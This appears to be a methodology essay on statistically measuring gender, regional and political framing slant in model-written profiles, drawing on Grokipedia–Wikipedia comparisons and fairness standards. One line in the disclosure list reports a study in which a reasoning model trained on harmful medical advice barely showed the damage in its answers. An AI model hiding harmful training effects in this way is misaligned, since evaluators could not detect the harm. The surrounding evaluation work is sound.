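A promising result from a search needs to be tested again on new data. Jerry Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of how retraining changes a model's behaviour. After a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two that had shifted most clearly and reported only the results from those questions. An evaluator who finds an unexpected gap in one trait could likewise test for it in text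 about people who weren't in the first sample.

### Gender and region together

An average gap can come from very different patterns. These shares of sentences that credit competence would produce the gap of 0.03 from the original example, with half of each gender from each region:

| Region | Men | Women | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Africa | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

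The whole gap comes from the African ministers. A regression can test whether the gender gap differs between the regions by including an interaction term, b₃ × woman × African, where b₃ estimates the difference. The standard error of b₃ here is 0.034, twice that of the average gap, because b₃ is the difference between two gaps, each estimated from half the people. An evaluator therefore needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect an average gap of the same size. Detecting an interaction of 0.03 would take about 1,000 women and 1,000 men, which is probably more than the number of suitable ministers.

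When each region is tested separately, one gap can be significant and the other not, even if the evidence that they differ is weak. In this example, the African gap has a p-value of 0.01 and the European gap is zero, but the p-value for the difference between the two gaps is 0.08.

Opposite effects can also cancel out, for example if a model gives men more credit for successes but judges their failures more harshly. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score did not change, although two of the seven kinds of behaviour had shifted. An evaluator should therefore report the gap for each prompt, region and kind of fact alongside the average. The extended mixed-effects model also helps, because a large spread in g_country can reveal opposite gaps even when b₁ is close to zero.

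### Showing that there is no slant

A non-significant result does not show that a model is even-handed. In the original example, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.003 to 0.063, so the results are compatible both with no gap and with a gap twice as large as the one observed. A very small study would almost always produce a non-significant result, however slanted the model was.

An evaluator needs an equivalence test to support a claim of no slant. The first step is to set a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a gap above the margin in men's favour, and a second does the same for women. If both gaps are ruled out at the 5 per cent level, the true gap is probably within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the margin.

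Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.03 and the observed gap is 0.005. With 100 people per group and five profiles per person, the interval runs from −0.023 to 0.033. It extends past the margin, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence. With 276 people per group, the interval would run from −0.012 to 0.022, and the evaluator could claim equivalence. That sample size would also give the test 80 per cent power if the true gap were zero. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of people needed for the same power.

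*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used an equivalence test to check that paired texts were of similar quality. Three people compared each of 250 pairs, and ordinary tests found no significant difference on any of the qualities rated. That alone did not show that the texts were equally good, so the study also tested whether each average rating lay within 0.30 of the midpoint of a five-point scale, and all of them did.

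The margin is the hardest part to justify. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) compares one model with several others and derives the margin from how much the others vary. That can show whether a model is unusual, but not whether it is fair. If every model gave women less credit for competence, none would stand out. For profiles, a better margin would come from evidence about how differences in wording affect readers.

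### How large a gap must be to matter

A gap of 0.03 means that the average ten-sentence profile of a man contains 0.3 more sentences crediting competence than a woman's, or about one extra sentence in every three profiles. This is easier to judge than a standardised effect size, which depends on the choice of standard deviation. The same gap is 0.30 standard deviations using the spread between people, 0.25 using the spread of five-profile averages, and 0.17 using the spread of single profiles. An evaluator who reports an effect size should state which standard deviation they used.

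*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, a study of biases in language, argues that even a small systematic bias can matter when models spread it through billions of interactions. This is plausible, but the same argument would justify worrying about a gap of any size. Evaluators need to know how readers use the texts to set a useful threshold.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Madera and colleagues. They asked 305 American professors to each read a one-page recommendation letter for a junior academic post. The letters differed only in one sentence and in whether the applicant was a man or a woman. The professors then rated the applicant's research competence from 1 to 7.

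| Type of sentence | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Irrelevant remark, about skiing and photography | 3.96 |
| Neutral endorsement | 3.78 |
| Faint praise ("better than average") | 3.52 |
| Hedge ("I am uncertain") | 3.43 |
| Negative remark about the applicant's skills | 2.89 |

Madera and colleagues report that negative remarks and hedges significantly lowered the ratings, while faint praise and irrelevant remarks did not. The result for negative remarks is convincing, but the result for hedges is less so. The published averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.12 for the difference between the hedged and neutral letters, even before any correction for multiple tests. None of the sentences significantly affected ratings of teaching, and readers did not penalise women significantly more than men for the same sentence.

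In real letters, negative remarks were 4 percentage points more common in women's letters. If each lowered the rating by 0.89 points, as in the experiment, women would lose an average of roughly 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, which is tiny. But each additional woman who got such a remark would lose 0.89 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Because a small average gap can mean a large loss for a few people, the report should include the share of people affected as well as the average.

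This experiment studied descriptions of people, but the applicant in its letters was invented. The earlier experiments, in which warm praise lowered the perceived competence of "Pat" and the politician Matthias Vogt, also used invented people. None of these experiments tested profiles written by a model, or readers who already knew the person described.

Hossain and colleagues studied writers rather than readers. They randomly assigned 123 students to write a career plan for an invented person without AI, with a neutral assistant, or with one instructed to follow gender stereotypes.

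| Assistance | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 63.2% | 12 points |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3 points |
| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24 points |

Students with the biased assistant also recommended a stereotypical occupation in 71 per cent of plans, compared with 45 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with the neutral assistant. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

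The abstract describes the gap with the biased assistant as significantly larger than both of the others. The published figures give a p-value of about 0.001 for the comparison with the neutral assistant, but about 0.09 for the comparison with no AI. The evidence that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping is weaker still, since the difference between the 12-point gap with no AI and the 3-point gap with the neutral assistant has a p-value of about 0.24. Each average comes from only 19 to 23 essays. The study concerns descriptions of people, and it shows that slanted suggestions can influence what a person writes. It doesn't show how much a model's ordinary slant would influence writers, because the researchers made the assistant biased on purpose.

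The largest experiments are only analogous, because they concern political issues rather than real people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with an assistant that suggested arguments in favour. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking.

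Participants who received biased suggestions moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, this included the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, and warning people about the bias did not help. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the participants who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

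These results suggest that people can absorb a slant without noticing it. But the assistant argued openly for one side of an issue, and the experiments measured only short-term effects. We therefore can't use a half-point shift in views on the death penalty to estimate how an extra "warm" affects a finance minister's reputation.

A direct experiment would show readers profiles with the same facts but different shares of sentences crediting competence, and ask how competent the person seems. If each 0.10 increase in that share raised the rating by 0.2 points, and the evaluator considered 0.1 points important, the margin for an equivalence test would be 0.05. The evaluator would still have to judge how many points are important, but others could see how they made that judgement.

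### What to disclose

NIST argues that evaluators should state their statistical model and its assumptions. It has also drafted voluntary practices for running benchmarks, which include a stage for analysis and reporting, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). For a study of framing slant, other researchers would need at least the following:

- The numbers of people, countries, prompts and texts in each group. Miller similarly recommends giving the number of clusters next to the number of questions.
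- The gap in its original units, with a confidence interval that allows for repeated profiles of the same person, as in "3.0 points, 95 per cent interval −0.3 to 6.3, 200 people, 1,000 profiles".
- The variation between people and between profiles of the same person, so that others can plan a larger study.
- The main measures and the date on which the evaluator fixed them, along with every other measure tested, including those that showed nothing.
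- The smallest gap the study had a good chance of detecting and, for any claim of no slant, the margin and the reason for choosing it.
- Refusals and exclusions in each group, and the scorer's error rates for each group.
- The model's settings, including whether it reasoned before answering. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on harmful medical advice, and the damage barely showed in its answers until the training data was 90 per cent harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers changed steadily as the harmful share grew.
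- The texts, the human labels, the analysis code and a file with each text's score and an identifier for its person, prompt and country. With only the two group averages, nobody could discover that an evaluator had counted 1,000 profiles as 1,000 people.

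## Separating the model's slant from the facts and from its sources

A large, statistically reliable gap between women's and men's profiles does not necessarily come from the model. The people's records may differ, in which case accurate texts about them should differ too. The model's sources may already frame women and men differently. The model may also add its own slant through the facts it includes, its wording or made-up details, such as the unsupported sentences in ChatGPT's recommendation letters. Real data usually mix all three causes, and no single comparison separates them.

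### Taking apart a 12-point gap

Suppose a model writes profiles, without a dossier, of 100 female and 100 male ministers matched on office and length of service. The evaluator scores these profiles, the Wikipedia articles on the same 200 people, and profiles the model wrote from one dossier with the name swapped.

| Texts | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
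| Free profiles | 52% | 40% | 12 points |
| Wikipedia articles on the same people | 45% | 38% | 7 points |
| Name swap on one dossier | 48% | 45% | 3 points |

The 12-point difference supports the claim that readers of the profiles see these women leading and deciding less often than these men. It doesn't show why, because two ministers with the same office and length of service can still have very different careers.

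The 7 points show that the difference also exists in human writing about the same people. Part of it may reflect facts about those people and part may be Wikipedia's framing, as *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* concluded.

The model's gap is 12 points and Wikipedia's is 7, a difference of 5. Both sets of texts describe the same people, so differences between those people's records can't explain the 5 points on their own. But the subtraction doesn't measure how wide a gap the records justify.

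| Gap the records justify | Slant in Wikipedia | Slant in the profiles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

In the top row, the women's and men's careers call for equally agentic language, so all 12 points are slant. In the bottom row, Wikipedia understates a real difference and the model describes it correctly. The model adds 5 points relative to Wikipedia in every row, but it adds anywhere from 12 points to none relative to the truth. Some of the 5 points may come from newspapers or other texts in the model's training data.

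Only the 3 points support a causal claim, since the facts were the same under both names. The figure might differ for another dossier, because the facts determine how much choice the model has in what to stress. In one of the biographies that Hossain and colleagues used, the student directs debating tournaments and tutors struggling first-year students, so a model can stress either activity. A dossier that lists only budgets and votes would leave less room for slant.

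The 3 points come from one dossier and the 5 points from 200 real careers, so subtracting again would not show that the name accounts for 3 of the 5 points and something else for the other 2.

The 5-point difference also needs a margin of error. The evaluator can subtract each person's Wikipedia score from their profile score, then compare the averages for men and women. If these individual differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.8 to 9.2 points.

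### Choosing a reference text

A reference text should resemble the model's text in everything except its author. A 150-word profile has room for only the main facts, while a 3,000-word article can also include committee posts and honorary degrees. If the gap in Wikipedia's opening sections were 10 points instead of 7, most of the slant the model appears to add would come from comparing a short text with a long one. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes the same mistake with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Simple comparisons of its output with its training data were misleading because the two differed in more than bias.

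One solution is to have the model write in the same genre. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) had Llama 2 write its own version of Wikipedia, with articles of at least 700 words, close to the average length of the originals, to look for differences in how the two versions mention gender alongside occupations. An evaluator can also give the model each Wikipedia article as its only source. If the gap then widens from 7 points in the originals to 9 in the model's versions, the model added the 2 points while rewriting, and no other source contributed directly.

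Many people have no reference text. Vlahos and colleagues started with 6,846 politicians whose parties had ideology scores, but found articles in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia for only 1,836. Missing articles can also distort a comparison by gender. According to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, women and people of colour are less likely to have articles than white men of similar notability. The women who remain in the sample may therefore be more notable than the men.

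Copying can also distort comparisons between groups, because a model adds no slant to the articles it copies and may copy one group's articles more often. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* found that Grokipedia was more likely to copy highly viewed pages unchanged and to rewrite pages with many references or recent disputes. If a model adds equal praise to every article it rewrites, but rewrites 60 per cent of women's articles and 30 per cent of men's, the average woman's article gains twice as much praise as the average man's. The evaluator should report the share of copies in each group and the results for rewritten articles alone.

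### Grokipedia and 1,614 American politicians

Koch and Posztos (November 2026) used Wikipedia as the reference text in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*. They compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,162 Democrats and Republicans in February 2026 and of 1,614 in November. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's "lean" is the average conservative probability minus the average liberal one.

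| February 2026 | Biographies | Average shift on Grokipedia | Share that moved right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 572 | 0.126 to the right | 89% |
| Democrats | 590 | 0.001 to the right | 53% |

The 95 per cent interval for Republicans runs from 0.117 to 0.135, and the interval for Democrats includes zero. The average shift across all 98,013 matched biographies, most of them about people outside American politics, was only 0.002, so Grokipedia's general style doesn't explain the Republican figure.

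Their example is a pair of sentences about Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio. Wikipedia's version is that "he signed the 'Heartbeat Bill', prohibiting abortions after a fetal heartbeat is detected". Grokipedia's begins, "A longstanding pro-life advocate, he signed the Ohio Heartbeat Bill in April 2019". The classifier's probability of a conservative author was 0.000005 for the Wikipedia sentence and 0.9999996 for the Grokipedia one.

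The party averages suggest that Grokipedia favours Republicans, but the politicians' voting records point to another explanation. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used DW-NOMINATE, a score based on roll-call votes that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In November, lean rose by 0.437 per unit of this score on Grokipedia and by 0.210 on Wikipedia, so it rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia. The difference between the encyclopedias follows this line:

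shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × DW-NOMINATE score

A politician at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, one at −0.3 hardly moves, and one at −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. The near-zero average for Democrats could therefore result from moderate Democrats moving right and very liberal Democrats moving left.

The formula also helps assess whether Grokipedia corrects a left-wing bias in Wikipedia, as Elon Musk intended. A simple correction would move everyone to the right by the same amount. The 0.067 term does this, but the 0.227 term moves politicians apart. Even the uniform shift could be a correction or a new slant, depending on where Wikipedia started.

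The ratio of the two slopes stayed near 2 among current members of Congress and in the third of pairs most similar in length. Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grokipedia gave extra help to politicians Musk supported. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for those in comparable races without its money. This comparison included only 58 politicians, so it could have missed a modest difference.

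The main weakness, which Koch and Posztos acknowledge, is that the classifier can't distinguish a text that sides with a politician from one that only reports the politician's views. Lean rises with ideology on Wikipedia too, so they infer that the classifier reacts to reported views. Grokipedia's slope could be steeper partly because its biographies devote a larger share of their sentences to politicians' positions. That would be a difference in selection, which is part of framing but not the same as siding with the politician.

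Koch and Posztos regard the DeWine sentence as framing. This seems right, since "pro-life" is the term that opponents of abortion use for themselves, and the opening phrase presents the signature as an act of conviction. But the sentence also says that the ban applies from about six weeks of pregnancy, which the law's critics tend to stress. The classifier's near-certainty doesn't reflect that mixture. Koch and Posztos conclude that only annotating individual sentences can separate the two explanations.

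They suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The results of Vlahos and colleagues only partly fit this. Their LLM judges rated Grokipedia as more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, which fits, but less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. Supporters of those politicians would presumably have written kinder articles. The studies measure different things in different sets of countries, so both could be right.

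### When the model supplies its own sources

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia within days of Grokipedia's launch. They split articles into short passages and used a language model to measure how similar in meaning Grokipedia's passages were to Wikipedia's. Average similarity was below 0.8 for articles on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, compared with 0.90 for articles that Grokipedia openly adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia's entries on politicians also cited a smaller share of high-quality sources and a larger share of low-quality ones than Wikipedia's did.

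The Grokipedia entry on Keir Starmer reported criticism of low prosecution rates for child sexual exploitation while he headed the prosecution service, an accusation Musk has also made. Triedman and Mantzarlis had the impression that Grokipedia gives controversies more prominence, but they call this anecdotal. They also warn that their similarity measure can miss a change of a single word or a switch from active to passive voice. "Has halved the deficit" and "the deficit has fallen" could therefore count as nearly the same text.

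They also found that Grokipedia contained about 1,050 links to public conversations with Grok, which makes it harder to separate the model's slant from that of its sources. The entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cited a conversation in which a user had asked Grok, "Can you dig up some dirt on Guy Verhofstadt please?" If an evaluator counts these conversations as sources, a slant that began with Grok will look like one that Grok inherited. References to the model's own output should have a separate code.

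No published study appears to compare Grokipedia's biographies by gender or by region. Existing work compares parties, ideologies, topics, citations or overall similarity, as in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025). Such a comparison would be fairly easy to make, because Koch and Posztos have already matched 98,013 pairs of biographies and Wikidata lists the gender and nationality of most of the people in them. A researcher could score the pairs for agentic language, competence and family mentions, then check whether the change from Wikipedia to Grokipedia differs between women and men with similar careers.

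### Rival standards of fairness

Whether a gap is unfair is a separate question from where it comes from. At least three standards of fairness are in use, and the same texts can be fair by one and unfair by another.

| Standard | What it requires | Verdict on the 12-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal description | The same average scores for both groups | Unfair by 12 points |
| Fidelity to the record | A gap no wider or narrower than the records justify | Unknown until someone assesses the records |
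| Fidelity to the sources | A gap no wider than in the sources | Unfair by 5 points, if Wikipedia represents the sources |

Research on "bias amplification" compares a model's bias with the bias in its training data, so its standard is fidelity to the sources. The 2024 survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* points out that this measure does not require a prior idea of equality between groups. That makes it easy to apply, but a model that exactly reproduced a sexist archive would show no amplification.

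Sauli Niinistö was president of Finland from 2012 to 2024 and left after two terms, the most the constitution allows. Alexander Lukashenko became president of Belarus in 1994, abolished term limits through a referendum and jailed opponents after the disputed 2020 election. A test that required equal descriptions of the two men would call for profiles with the same tone, so a model would have to flatter Lukashenko or find fault with Niinistö. It would also call for equally agentic language, even though an accurate account of a crackdown describes many orders and arrests. A test of fidelity to sources would depend on which sources the model had, so a model trained mainly on Belarusian state media could praise Lukashenko and pass.

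Fidelity to the record is the most sensible standard here, because the two men did different things. The choice of standard also affects how we read a finding from Vlahos and colleagues. Their judges rated Grokipedia as more favourable to politicians from parties committed to free elections and democratic norms, but this pattern was not statistically significant on Wikipedia. By the standard of equal description, Grokipedia's pattern is a bias, but it may also be partly accurate if the judges mistook justified criticism of authoritarian politicians for bias against them.

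Slant is harder to judge in a profile of someone whose career was shaped by discrimination, because the record itself is unfair. The mathematician Emmy Noether came to Göttingen in 1915, but the university would not let a woman lecture in her own right. For several years she taught courses that the university announced under the name of her colleague David Hilbert. She never became a full professor. An accurate profile of Noether will contain more refusals and fewer titles than one of Hilbert. Requiring equal shares of agentic sentences in the two profiles could push a model to leave out the discrimination or to give her authority she did not have. Following the sources closely could be worse, since the course lists present her as Hilbert's assistant.

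Judging text by its fidelity to the record works better, but only if the evaluator decides which record counts. Noether ranks far below Hilbert by posts held, but she is among the leading mathematicians of the century by her work, which includes a theorem that modern physics relies on. Wording also matters, because "She never became a full professor" and "Göttingen never made her a full professor" are both true, but only the second points to the university as the cause.

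Noether's case is an extreme example of a common pattern. *Female participation in science in the past 125 years* (2026) analysed more than 220 million publications. Until the 1990s, only about a quarter of scientific authors were women, and they were less likely than men to be the corresponding author, a sign of a leading role. In its data, women now hold lead roles almost in proportion to their share of authors. Lead authorship is therefore a less suspect measure of merit for scientists who started recently than for those who started in 1960.

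Each of the three standards suits a different kind of test. When the facts are identical, as in a name swap, it is reasonable to expect equal descriptions. When real careers differ, the profiles should follow the record. Comparing a model with its sources is most useful for finding where a gap came from, so a developer can decide whether to change the source texts or the model's training.

### Does the evaluator need a neutral viewpoint?

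Judging whether a text is faithful to a person's record assumes that someone can say what the record is worth. Some economists consider halving a deficit an achievement, while others consider it a mistake because they would rather have spent the money on hospitals. Buyl and colleagues cite a broader objection from the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, that the idea of ideological neutrality is ill-posed and possibly harmful. They also draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who defends "agonistic pluralism", a form of democracy in which rival ideologies compete openly instead of giving way to a supposedly neutral consensus.

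On this view, a society's idea of neutrality comes from its own culture and ideology. Buyl and colleagues conclude that laws requiring neutral models are open to political abuse. They would prefer rules that make developers disclose their design choices and that prevent a few models from dominating the market.

This is a strong objection to any claim that a profile of Lukashenko or a verdict on a budget is neutral. It is much weaker against a name swap. The evaluator only has to check whether the model praises Hanna Reske and Jonas Tolk equally for halving a deficit, without deciding how much praise that deserves. A socialist newspaper and a free-market one could disagree about every budget and both pass, as long as neither changed its verdict with the minister's sex.

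The swap still rests on the moral judgement that equal records deserve equal treatment, but Mouffe's argument for open competition between ideologies gives no obvious reason to reject that judgement. The conclusion is narrower, though, because a model that is equally flattering or equally harsh to every finance minister will pass.

### When a correction overshoots

A developer who finds a slant may retrain the model or instruct it to avoid stereotypes, but either remedy can overcorrect. Suppose the records of the 200 ministers justify 4 points of the 12-point gap in free profiles. If the developer retrains the model until men and women have the same average score, the new profiles will be slanted by 4 points in women's favour.

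Training can change a gap a great deal. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared versions of OLMo 7B, an open model, with its training data. The base version under-represented women in various occupations more than the data did. Versions with further training to follow instructions substantially raised the share of women in most occupations. Whether they overshot depends on the target, which could be the training data, actual employment or an equal split. The study measured who appeared in the texts rather than how the texts described them, but it does show that results for a base model may be a poor guide to the version people use.

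To test a revised model, the evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same name swaps and keep the sign of each gap. A positive gap here means more agentic language for men.

| | Old model | Revised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in agentic sentences | +3.0 points | −2.0 points |
| 95 per cent interval | 1.8 to 4.2 | −3.2 to −0.8 |

The gap is smaller, but the slant has changed direction, as it did in ChatGPT's professor reviews when Wan and Chang told the model to avoid bias. The tests must therefore be two-sided, and showing that the correction worked requires an equivalence test. With a margin of 1 point either way, the revised model would fail that test.

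The dossiers and prompts should be new to the developer, since a model can learn to behave well on familiar examples. Some dossiers should also describe poor records. Imagine that the revised model writes about ministers who halved the deficit and ministers who doubled it:

| Dossier | Sentences crediting competence, woman's name | Sentences crediting competence, man's name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deficit halved | 40% | 40% |
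| Deficit doubled | 25% | 15% |

The model describes men's and women's successes alike but describes women's failures more leniently. A test that used only successful ministers would miss this. The evaluator should also compare each group's scores with those from the old model, because a developer can close a gap by making descriptions of women more favorable or descriptions of men less favorable.

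Correcting slant can also make the text less accurate. If training teaches a model to avoid communal language about women, the model may leave out the four months Reske spent listening to the unions, even though that patience produced the pension agreement. Coding which dossier facts appear before and after the correction would reveal the loss. Testing the model on a dossier in which the minister's main achievement is a negotiation, and comparing the result with what it writes from the same facts under a man's name, would also reveal it.
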